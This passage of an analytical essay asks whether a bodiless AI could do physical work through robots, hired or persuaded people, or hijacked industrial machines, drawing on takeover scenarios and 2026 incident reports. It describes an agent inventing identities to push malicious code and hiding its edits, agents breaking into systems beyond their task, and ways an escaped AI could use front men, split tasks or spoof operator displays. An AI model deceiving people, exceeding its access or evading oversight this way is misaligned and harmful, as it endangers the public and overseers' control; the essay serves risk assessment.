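METR, the organisation where Cotra works, measures AI's progress in software by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete on half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. There is no established equivalent for physical work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the time horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for AI at coding and mathematics.

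How long a physical task takes is a poor guide to how hard it is for a robot. A robotaxi can drive all day, but π0.5 failed every time at fitting a peg into a hole, which takes a person a few seconds. Coding tasks get harder as they get longer because there is more to understand and remember, but a long physical job may just be a short one repeated. In that case, the robot's failure rate at each step matters more than the total time.

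Project Fetch still allows a rough comparison. Opus 4.7 completed programming work that had taken people three to six hours, but it could not nudge a ball across a room. In Berman and colleagues' tests, models that controlled an arm directly failed at least 94% of the time at tasks that take a person seconds. On METR's definition, their horizon for handling objects would be shorter than the time a person needs for those tasks. A VLA would have a longer horizon on tasks it had trained for, but that horizon would be a poor guide to whether it could do a new task.

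### How many robots there are

Most working robots are industrial arms that repeat programmed movements in factories. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. There are far fewer driverless taxis. Waymo recalled just over 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct how they behaved around school buses, which suggests its fleet was about that size at the time.

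Humanoids are rarer than industrial arms, and nobody knows exactly how many have shipped. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* reports that Chinese makers shipped 14,400 in 2025, roughly 80% of the world's total, which implies about 18,000 worldwide. Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives figures from the research firms Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global and from a Chinese industry alliance. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* reports the count by the research firm IDC. The highest figure comes from a Chinese industry committee, whose report Tao and Zhang (2026) describe in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

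| Who counted | Whose robots | Shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | All makers | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | All makers | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | All makers | About 25,000 |
| Industry alliance | Chinese makers only | Over 30,000 |
| Industry committee | Chinese makers only | Over 40,000 |

The organizations counting humanoids probably disagree about which machines qualify, since some have wheels instead of legs. The three research firms' figures are fairly close, while both high figures come from industry groups. Counterpoint later counted over 38,000 humanoids for the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Together with the 2025 figure, the total is somewhat more than 50,000 in under two years.

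Many of these robots do not do the kind of work an AI would need. Counterpoint found that over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, which by its count leaves fewer than about 9,000 for everything else. Some of the demand comes from robotics itself, since the Chinese government has set up "robot schools" where machines perform tasks to produce training data.

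A shipped humanoid may be dancing in a theme park or standing in a laboratory, so the number shipped is weak evidence for the claim in the committee's report that humanoids have moved past small trials into routine use. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one Chinese theme park chain by the end of 2026. Vedomosti reports that factories, warehouses and logistics firms still use humanoids mostly in experimental projects, though it mentions that Galbot's pharmacy robots have gone from a trial to daily operation. The numbers outside China are tiny. IDC credits the American company Figure with only dozens of robots in six months, and Yeniçağ describes Agility, Apptronik, 1X and Boston Dynamics as still concentrating on development.

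### How large the gap is, task by task

In autumn 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much physical work in the US today's robots can do. According to the index, they can do about three-quarters of physical tasks but compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of them. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) gives the breakdown. Robots can do about 24% of physical tasks in less controlled places, and driving jobs rank highest. They can do about half only in settings built for them, such as an assembly line. They can't do the remaining 26% because they lack the fine motor skill or balance.

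The index's three-quarters figure and the 24% success rate on new tasks measure different things. The index covers every kind of robot, while the test of π0.5 measured one model's versatility. A bottling machine and a welding arm can each do their own job but not the other's. To replace human workers with today's robots, an AI would need a great many specialised machines, and people would first have to build the settings those machines work in.

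Cost is less of a barrier for an AI that doesn't need to make a profit. A warehouse packing robot already costs slightly less than a person, at $45,400 a year compared with $49,000. Automating welding, cleaning or dishwashing costs about four to six times as much as hiring someone, which a government or an AI with enough money could pay. But much of the cost is for equipment, so the AI would also need someone to make it.

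The table sets the measured results against what a person can do.

| Task | Best result | Compared with people | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting to a robot dog and programming it | Four tasks in under 10 minutes | About 19 times faster than non-specialists with AI help | Two human teams, one type of robot |
| Driving a taxi | Paid service without a driver | Good enough to replace the driver in some cities | Works only in chosen areas |
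| Following a person with a drone | Better than software by people and AI together | No test against a human pilot | One office, low speed |
| Finding the way round an office | No model completed a lap | Far worse | Few trials, and newer models exist |
| Handling objects in tasks it trained for | 93.5% success | Speed unknown | Simulated, and the developer's own test |
| Handling objects in new tasks | 24% success | Far worse | One model, apparently simulated |
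| Finding small things by touch | No score | Far worse, in the view of roboticist Ludovic Righetti | Expert opinion, not a test |

Simulated scores probably overstate what robots can do. The age of the tests tends to have the opposite effect, because Berman and colleagues found that the models' scores rose with most new generations, and developers have released stronger models since. The figure for new handling tasks is the least certain. It is also the most important, because maintaining an unfamiliar machine consists mostly of such tasks.

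## Could an AI get people to do its physical work?

Robots still fail at most tasks they weren't trained for, but electricians and mechanics handle such tasks every day. An AI that could get these people to work for it would need robots much less. This is the most common reply to the view that weak robotics protects people.

People routinely work for someone they have never met. Most employees of a large company haven't met its owners, and a builder may take an order by email from a customer he never sees. An AI with money and an email account could presumably place the same order. If paying people didn't work, it could try persuasion, deception or threats.

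### What kind of AI the argument assumes

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies. It has no body, but it can do anything online that a remote worker can, including ordering materials and giving people directions. Amodei compares it to a country of 50 million geniuses, which he thinks would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

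He thinks the best objection to this is that the AI has no body. His main reply is that it could take control of existing robots or build new ones. He also doubts that control requires physical presence, since people already do many things for others they have never met. A footnote adds that AI could manipulate large numbers of people or pay them. He does not estimate how many people it would need.

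Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, put more weight on human help. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book, they suggest that an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. They think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. They also compare AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. But an AI that had just escaped would lack a crime boss's existing organisation and reputation for punishing disobedience.

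The supplement gives an early example of AI coordinating people: language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Attending an event requires no skill or commitment, so the example is weak evidence about whether an AI could get people to repair a generator.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky assumes a much less capable AI, one that can do roughly what a person can do from a computer. Using Cotra's estimates, he calculates that the computing power needed to train the first such AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that all the copies want to overthrow humanity and work together.

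In Karnofsky's account, these copies would at first need only a few human allies, who could rent servers and buy property in their own names. In return, the AI might give them valuable inventions or instructions for making money. The authorities would find a headquarters set up this way hard to detect because it would officially belong to a person. From there, the AI could earn money, recruit more people and set up robots to make military equipment, with machines later doing much of the work.

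In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, the AI needs very few human helpers because it can invent something to do the rest of the work, an ability nobody can test today. Karnofsky's scenario requires no superhuman ability, but a vast number of AI copies must share one goal and keep it secret. Researchers can test some of the abilities that both scenarios require, such as persuading and hiring strangers and instructing beginners.

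### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

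On a 100-point scale, the AI models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Debaters still did worse than the AI after eight hours of coaching, including practice against it. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half.

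Another experiment measured how much people gave to charity after a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

Giving away part of a £1 windfall is a much smaller sacrifice than working for a stranger. The effects also didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. This would hardly matter if an AI needed someone's help for an afternoon, but it would matter a great deal if the person had to take risks for it for a year. The participants had also agreed to talk for several minutes, whereas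 most people can ignore a message from a stranger.

The experiments' findings on deception are more worrying. Some of the AI models made far more inaccurate claims than the human persuaders did, but participants were about as likely to think their partner had made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were false.

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive strangers who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI models could break into a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, which required the maintainer's approval. The agent invented several identities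 and used them to pressure the maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the student who raised the alarm did not know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt himself when a second account sided with it. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and found that he had been right.

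Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Anthropic later called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). But AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that the people were real, and says the test conditions partly enabled its behaviour.

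The attempt failed, but its targets were unusually well placed to resist it because they could read the code and run it safely. A driver who receives a sealed box and an address has no similar way to check what the job is for. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

### Hiring people

An AI that pays people does not have to be very persuasive. OpenAI published an early example in 2023 along with its model GPT-4. Researchers from the group that later became METR tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker did the job. A researcher had to operate the website for the model.

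AI agents can now hire workers themselves. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets them search for workers by skill and location, post jobs and arrange payment through software. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February. The jobs had attracted 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25 per worker. About a third of the listings were posted through channels meant for software, although a person may have directed some of those.

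Very little of this work seems to have been done. The listings offered places for 12,049 workers, but only about 295 appear to have been filled. Requesters had marked 37 jobs as complete, but 35 of those had no worker. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page and completed the task, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who had the same experience and earned nothing.

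By the end of May, RentAHuman had more listings, but it was not clear that more work was being completed. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, and found that requesters had cancelled 531. After he removed advertisements and other irrelevant posts, 779 remained. Nearly half asked for something physical, but only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, and those came from 20 account names. Two rival websites were almost empty. RentAHuman's profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions data collection for robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat, but gives no figures for completed jobs.

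These studies show that willing workers are easy to find, but because they looked only at listings, they cannot show how well an AI would manage people after hiring them. AI agents do not yet have the money, authority and competence to employ these workers. An AI also would not need a website made for the purpose, since ordinary couriers, builders and electricians take orders from strangers too.

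A remote employer also has to find out whether the work was done properly. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the listings asked for a photograph as proof and 27% for a video. Current AI models are fairly good at understanding pictures of physical scenes, so they could check many jobs this way, such as whether a cable is in the right socket. But a photograph may not show whether a bolt is tight enough, and a dishonest worker can send an old picture, so an AI might need to pay a second person to inspect the work.

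### Instructions and manual skill

Willing workers are little use if they do not know how to do the job. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of skill. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

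Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them any laboratory techniques. They received a goal for each task and had to work out the procedure, equipment and materials themselves. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

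Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI reducing people's chance of success by about three-quarters or making success more than two and a half times as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of those with it would succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

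Other results suggest AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with AI also finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results, which makes it weaker evidence.

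The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some skills better by watching, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This fits the idea that much practical knowledge is tacit. An AI that can describe a procedure correctly may still be unable to teach someone the manual skills for it in eight weeks.

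The trial used models from mid-2025. Newer ones might do better, particularly if they could watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture.

The trial also tested beginners. An AI with money could instead hire experienced technicians, who would already have the missing skill, and would only have to tell them what it wanted. The trial is therefore much better evidence of limits on an AI that has to train whoever it can find than on one that can recruit from an existing trade. But specialists are scarcer than beginners and more likely to recognise what they are making, which is a disadvantage for an AI that wants to hide its purpose.

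### What the workers would cost

Suppose an AI employed 1,000 people at $20 an hour. A full-time year is about 2,000 hours, so the wages would be:

1,000 × $20 × 2,000 = $40 million a year

Ten million people at the same rate would cost $400 billion a year. Cotra guesses that an AI would need thousands of people to run a society, and Lee guesses tens of millions. These guesses lie towards opposite ends of this range.

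Both totals leave out buildings, tools, materials and taxes, and skilled workers would cost more. But the exact wage hardly matters when the totals differ by a factor of 10,000. Many medium-sized companies could afford $40 million, while only the largest states could easily afford $400 billion.

A thousand people could probably build and staff a laboratory, or keep several data centres running, because they could buy everything else, including steel, electricity and computer chips, from an economy that employs billions. An AI that had to replace those suppliers would need to pay for whole industries. Hired labour could therefore make an AI dangerous long before it could make the AI independent of the rest of the economy.

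An AI would need even less human help to escape, since one person who rents computers and pays the electricity bill might be enough to keep some copies of it running. Hired workers cannot make an AI self-sufficient on their own, but they could help build the machines that would replace them.

Different AIs might get the money from different sources. Karnofsky expects his copies to earn it through research and financial trading. Amodei puts the value of all human labour at $60 trillion a year. He calculates that a company could earn $3 trillion a year by supplying labour to a quarter of the market at a fifth of the human cost. Ten million workers would cost about $400 billion, or 13% of that. But the money would belong to the company, so an AI would have to control the company or steal from it to spend any on its own projects. For an AI that had recently escaped, $40 million would be a more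 realistic budget than $400 billion.

AI would have a clear advantage over human employers in how closely it could supervise workers. Companies limit supervision because managers are expensive. With several hundred million copies, Karnofsky's AI could assign more than ten to each of ten million workers, to answer questions and check results all day. Running the copies would also cost money, because they need computing power.

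### Would people notice or refuse?

The obvious objection is that people talk. Suppose that everyone who knows the truth about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in any given year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With 1,000 people, it is over 99.99%. The 1% is only an illustration, but almost any realistic figure would make a large conspiracy very hard to keep secret.

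This calculation applies only to people who know what they are part of. As Mehta and Deshkumar point out, workers on RentAHuman see a description of the task but not its purpose. They also cannot tell whether they are working for a person, because 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including every listing posted through the channels for software. A courier who believes she is delivering cooling equipment to an ordinary data centre has no secret to reveal. An AI could also split a suspicious project into jobs that each look innocent, although whoever puts the pieces together might recognise the result.

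Whether people refuse a job also depends on how it looks. Many would turn down a job that looked illegal or cruel, and software can catch the crudest requests. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings as suspect, with one false alarm. The website had no such screening at the time. But a rule that catches a request for fake accounts would let through an order for electrical work. For ordinary jobs, the AI could replace workers who left, as any business does. It would need fear, or the kind of loyalty that political leaders inspire, only when it asked people to take serious risks.

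Checks on payments and identity are harder to avoid. An AI would face checks by banks, landlords and tax offices, as well as the checks by cloud computing companies that Bengio and colleagues describe. The usual answer is that a human acts as a front for the AI, like the ally Karnofsky describes, who rents property in his own name. To the bank, the AI's operation then looks like any other small business with a human owner.

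A front man can handle the paperwork for an AI, but the AI then depends on him because the bank account and the lease are legally his. If he keeps the money, the AI can't take him to court without revealing itself. It could threaten him, but that would give him a reason to go to the police. Using many fronts who don't know about each other could reduce the risk, though each new recruit is another person who might expose the AI. If the authorities discover the arrangement, they can freeze the accounts.

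Size is a problem even for a business that looks legitimate. A new employer of 1,000 people would attract little attention in a large economy, but one with ten million would have several times as many people as the US armed forces, and journalists, competitors, trade unions and tax inspectors would want to know who was behind it. An AI could spread the workers across thousands of companies, but they would still compete for the same staff and materials, and unusual demand tends to push up prices.

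An AI that already helped run existing companies could avoid this problem. Karnofsky expects businesses to use AI systems throughout the economy because doing so is profitable. Such systems might assign jobs, order materials and schedule repairs for workers whom people had hired long before. If a scheduling program sent a maintenance crew to the wrong site, the crew would probably assume there was a good reason. The AI would not have to recruit anyone, pass an identity check or find money for wages. It would have to hide the diverted work from managers and auditors, who might notice missing materials or output, so diverting a small share of the work would be safer than diverting a large one.

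Secrecy, refusal and identity checks are therefore much weaker obstacles when the work looks like ordinary business. They become stronger again if people discover that an AI is giving the orders. A government could then tell everyone to stop, and workers who had seen nothing wrong with their jobs would have to decide whether to keep working for the AI.

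## Could an AI act through machines that are already connected?

Millions of pumps, valves, vehicles and factory machines already take commands from computers. An AI that could send those commands would get some physical work done without hiring anyone or owning a robot. Workers can refuse an order once they learn that an AI gave it, but a pump runs on any valid command, whoever sent it. How much the AI could do depends on the machine and on the AI's goal.

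### How software moves machinery

A town might use a pump to fill its water tower. A sensor measures the water level, and a programmable logic controller (PLC) switches on the pump's motor when the level falls too low. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026) describes PLCs as the small industrial computers that open valves, run pumps and control machinery. A network connects the controller to a screen where an operator can watch the level and change the settings. The motor is the actuator, and the whole setup is a cyber-physical system, which means physical equipment controlled by networked computers.

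An outsider's command has to follow the same route. It must get onto the network, reach a computer with authority over the controller, and make the controller drive the motor. None of this takes robotic skill, because the engineers who installed the pump have already dealt with the physical side. They may also have fitted protection that doesn't depend on software, such as a spring-loaded relief valve that opens under high pressure even if the controller is sending the wrong instructions.

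An AI with this kind of access might have three abilities. It could stop a machine. It could misuse the machine by making it do its ordinary work at the wrong time, in the wrong place or in the wrong amount. Or it could put the machine to new work.

| Machine | Stopping it | Misusing it | New work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water pump | The tower runs dry | Pumps at the wrong time or pressure | None that a pump can do |
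| Tractor | The field goes unploughed | Drives or sprays in the wrong place | Repairing another tractor |
| Delivery drone | The parcel never leaves | Flies elsewhere or films people | Mending a power line |
| Welding arm | The production line halts | Makes weak welds | Assembling a different product |

Stopping a machine can take so little skill that it happens by accident. According to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to help adapt an attack from one model of controller to another and unintentionally destroyed some of the hardware. Claude still needed a lot of human guidance. Misusing a machine is harder than stopping it, because the AI has to know what the equipment is for and what will happen when a setting changes. An AI needs general robotic skill only for new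 kinds of work, which often require a different machine as well.

Whether an AI could put a connected machine to new work, or only misuse it, depends on how versatile the machine is. A bottling machine only fills bottles, but a computer-controlled cutting tool can make any part that fits inside it, given a digital design and a piece of metal. An automated laboratory can run many different experiments with the same equipment. Without any robotic skill of its own, an AI could get such machines to make something their owners never intended.

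### Noah Smith's change of mind

The blogger Noah Smith once thought that language models could do none of this. In Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he considered the ways humanity might die out, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and extermination by robots, and found no plausible way for a language model to cause any of them. He argued that these models could only talk, and only after someone typed a message. A model could tell a person to do something, he wrote, but there was "really no way" it could tell a robot.

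By 2026 he had become much more worried. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he says he had overlooked that code is also a language, and is easier to learn than most because a program can check whether the code works. Language models had become agents that write and run software with little human help, so they could control machines that run on software. The experiments in which Claude programmed a robot dog are a small-scale example.

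One of Smith's new worries is a software strike. Nearly all farm and food-processing machinery in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of it before long. An AI could then send out a harmful update or wipe the programs, and he thinks people would begin to starve within weeks. People might also have forgotten how to fix the code. He cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which software developers who used AI to learn a new tool scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than those who learned without it.

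Smith nevertheless ranks this low among his fears, because no company has a monopoly on AI. If the model that wrote the harvesters' software turned against people, they could probably call in a rival model to repair it. He grants that this might not work if all the AIs colluded or the hostile one locked people out of the machines.

The repair argument is a good one for software, but the rival has to be a truly different system, since copies of one model may share a fault or a goal. It also has to work quickly, because a ripe crop would spoil during a month of debugging. The rival can only rewrite code, so if the attack has burnt out the controllers, as happened by accident in Forescout's test, someone has to make and fit new ones. However, Smith doesn't estimate how long stored food would last, and an attack outside the harvest season would leave more time for repairs.

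His greatest fear concerns automated laboratories. He imagines a terrorist who strips a model of its safeguards, has it design dangerous viruses and then has it take over robotic laboratories to produce them. He says he is no expert in biology and doesn't know whether this is possible. The AI in this scenario is obeying a person, so this is misuse rather than loss of control, but an AI acting for itself could use the same connection. Automation might remove the obstacle that beginners seemed to face in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a lack of manual skill, though people would still have to stock the laboratory with materials and check that its products behaved as the AI had predicted.

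Smith still isn't very worried about an army of robots. He argues that an AI would need to control the whole chain from mines to chip factories to robot factories before it could do without people, and robotics is still rudimentary. He expects AI to need humans as its agents in the physical world for years. His change of mind was therefore limited to AI stopping or misusing machines, and he still roughly thinks that weak robotics protects people where an AI would need machines to do new work.

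### How far AI agents have got

Smith's argument assumes that an AI can get into the machines. AISI, the UK institute, tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system at the end. In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it, though AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the control system, so their failures did not test whether they could attack it.

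AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10. These networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model began with a foothold inside. The results therefore show that a model can carry out a long attack once it has access, but not that it could get past a working security team.

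The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton went further by using real equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with controllers from several manufacturers, a motor, a robot arm and a network divided into office, intermediate and production zones. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports the testers gave two leading AI models the limits of the network and general directions, but no technical documents. The models had to ask a person for approval before exploiting any weakness or moving anything.

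The AI agents met their objectives in all eight scenarios. One attack went from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes, Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. In another scenario, an agent found a robot arm, worked out its safety zones and limits of movement, and moved it within minutes. The agents also recovered from mistakes. After altering an unused copy of the operators' display, they found and altered the live one.

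Changing the display may be the most important of these results, because an AI that can alter both a process and its display could cause damage while operators see everything running normally. But moving a robot arm a short way is misuse at most. The agents did not use the arm to perform a task, and language models have done very badly at handling objects this way. Booz Allen calls its findings preliminary, and it has a reason to stress the danger because it sells cybersecurity services.

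Outside laboratories, the known AI-assisted attacks on industrial equipment have achieved less, and people directed them. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into several Mexican government bodies, including a water utility serving the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, a report by Dragos, which sells industrial security, describes how Claude identified a route towards the utility's control systems although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in them. Claude then tried to guess the password and failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls. It says that current models offer no new ways of attacking industrial equipment, but make such equipment easier to find and reduce the time and knowledge an attacker needs.

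In August 2026, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and several other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written programs against Siemens controllers in American factories, power systems and water plants. The agencies called the threat active, but according to *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, most of the activity was scouting and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

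In all these cases, the AI was doing what someone had asked, but in other incidents in 2026, AI agents entered real systems that nobody had told them to enter. The most serious was the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were trying to succeed at a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations its models may have affected. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged intrusions, which they blame on tests mistakenly left open to the internet. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health care in June. When it was blocked, it broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics and reached three other government systems. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government.

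None of these accounts describes an agent operating physical equipment. The Australian site holds summary statistics, and Hugging Face hosts models and data. Meta has not explained what its model changed inside another company's systems. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI knows of no real-world harm from the unsanctioned actions in its own tests. The incidents are evidence about agents' willingness to cross boundaries, and Booz Allen's test is evidence about their ability to move machinery, but nobody has reported an agent doing both at once in a real plant.

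US agencies now treat unprompted intrusions as a separate category. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that voluntary guidance from October 2026 defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or attacker.

Good defences still seem to stop AI attacks. The testing firm Irregular, whose misconfigured test had let Meta's model onto the internet, later evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at every simulated network attack in one set of tasks but at only 52% of the evasion tasks. It never succeeded against fully hardened targets. So an AI's reach depends largely on how many important machines lack such defences.

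### One software update away

Among connected machines, robots come closest to doing new work. Vermeer and colleagues warn in their RAND paper that a single software update could make millions of them serve an adversary. Updates are a worrying route because one can reach every robot of a given model, and owners expect their machines to install it. The adversary in the paper could be a hostile state, a criminal group or an AI that nobody controls.

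The claim is about the future and assumes artificial general intelligence, which the paper defines as AI capable of any intellectual task a human can do. The worst cases also need robots that move freely, handle objects well and carry enough computing power to run such an AI on board. Today's millions of connected machines are mostly cars, drones, vacuum cleaners and other devices with a narrow purpose, and only a tiny share are humanoids. A hostile update could make a vacuum cleaner spy on its owner, but it could not add the hardware needed to handle objects.

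The warning applies more strongly to robots whose hardware is more capable than their software, because an update could let them do without an operator what they now do only under remote control. Owners would welcome such an update from the manufacturer, but it would also make the robots far more useful to anyone who hijacked them.

A single update would not reach every make of robot, because manufacturers run their own systems. An AI would have to break into many companies, find a flaw that many robots share, or wait for a few companies to dominate the market. Chinese makers already ship most of the world's humanoids, and the RAND paper treats dependence on Chinese suppliers as a security risk for the United States. As Smith argues about tractors, an AI might not need to hack the robots if the manufacturer used it to write their updates.

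The paper arranges its safeguards in three layers. The first is design. Engineers should give each robot only the features its job requires, so that a floor-cleaning robot has no arms and a care robot has a limited grip. The second layer is security, which covers both tampering and hacking. The third is law, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and some outright bans. Among the paper's examples are:

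- allowing software updates only at authorised charging stations, through a cable
- blocking wireless commands except from an authorised controller
- requiring every mobile robot to have a safe way to shut down
- forbidding a general AI to write or install a robot's control software without direct human approval
- banning the civilian sale of armed robots that run on general AI.

These measures would make mass hijacking harder, but some of them conflict. A remote shutdown switch lets people stop a hijacked robot, but it also lets an attacker who steals the right credentials stop every healthy one. The paper recommends encrypting these channels, which helps only as long as the keys stay secret. It also suggests banning general AI from robots' operating systems and using narrower AI instead. That would be awkward to enforce, since the most advanced robots already combine a language model for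 planning with another model for controlling the body, and regulators would have to decide which models count as general.

Specialised designs have a drawback too, because companies are building humanoids so that one machine might do many jobs. That versatility also makes a hijacked humanoid dangerous. Vermeer and colleagues concede that few measures, if any, would restrict risky combinations without hurting competitiveness, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. They still think the rules are worth writing now, because changing designs is cheaper before millions of robots are in use.

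Robots that run on language models can also inherit their vulnerability to jailbreaking, in which someone words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robev and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing this vulnerability in commercial robots, including four-legged ones and driving assistants. Researchers have used it to get robots to accept dangerous instructions. An attacker can do this with a message or even a picture, without replacing the robot's software. As with any misuse, the robot can still do only what it was already able to do.

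### Drones

Drones have some of the mobility that the RAND paper treats as a concern, and they already fly largely by software. In a 2025 paper mainly about civilian machines, Perlo and colleagues noted that AI-controlled drones designed to kill already existed, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat.

An AI could send new orders to a drone in flight over a radio link, but if the drone relies on that link, jamming it may make the drone useless. A drone that navigates on its own is harder to jam, but an AI would have to change its instructions before take-off. To keep control of a large fleet against resistance, an AI would want drones that can receive orders by radio and navigate on their own if the link is lost.

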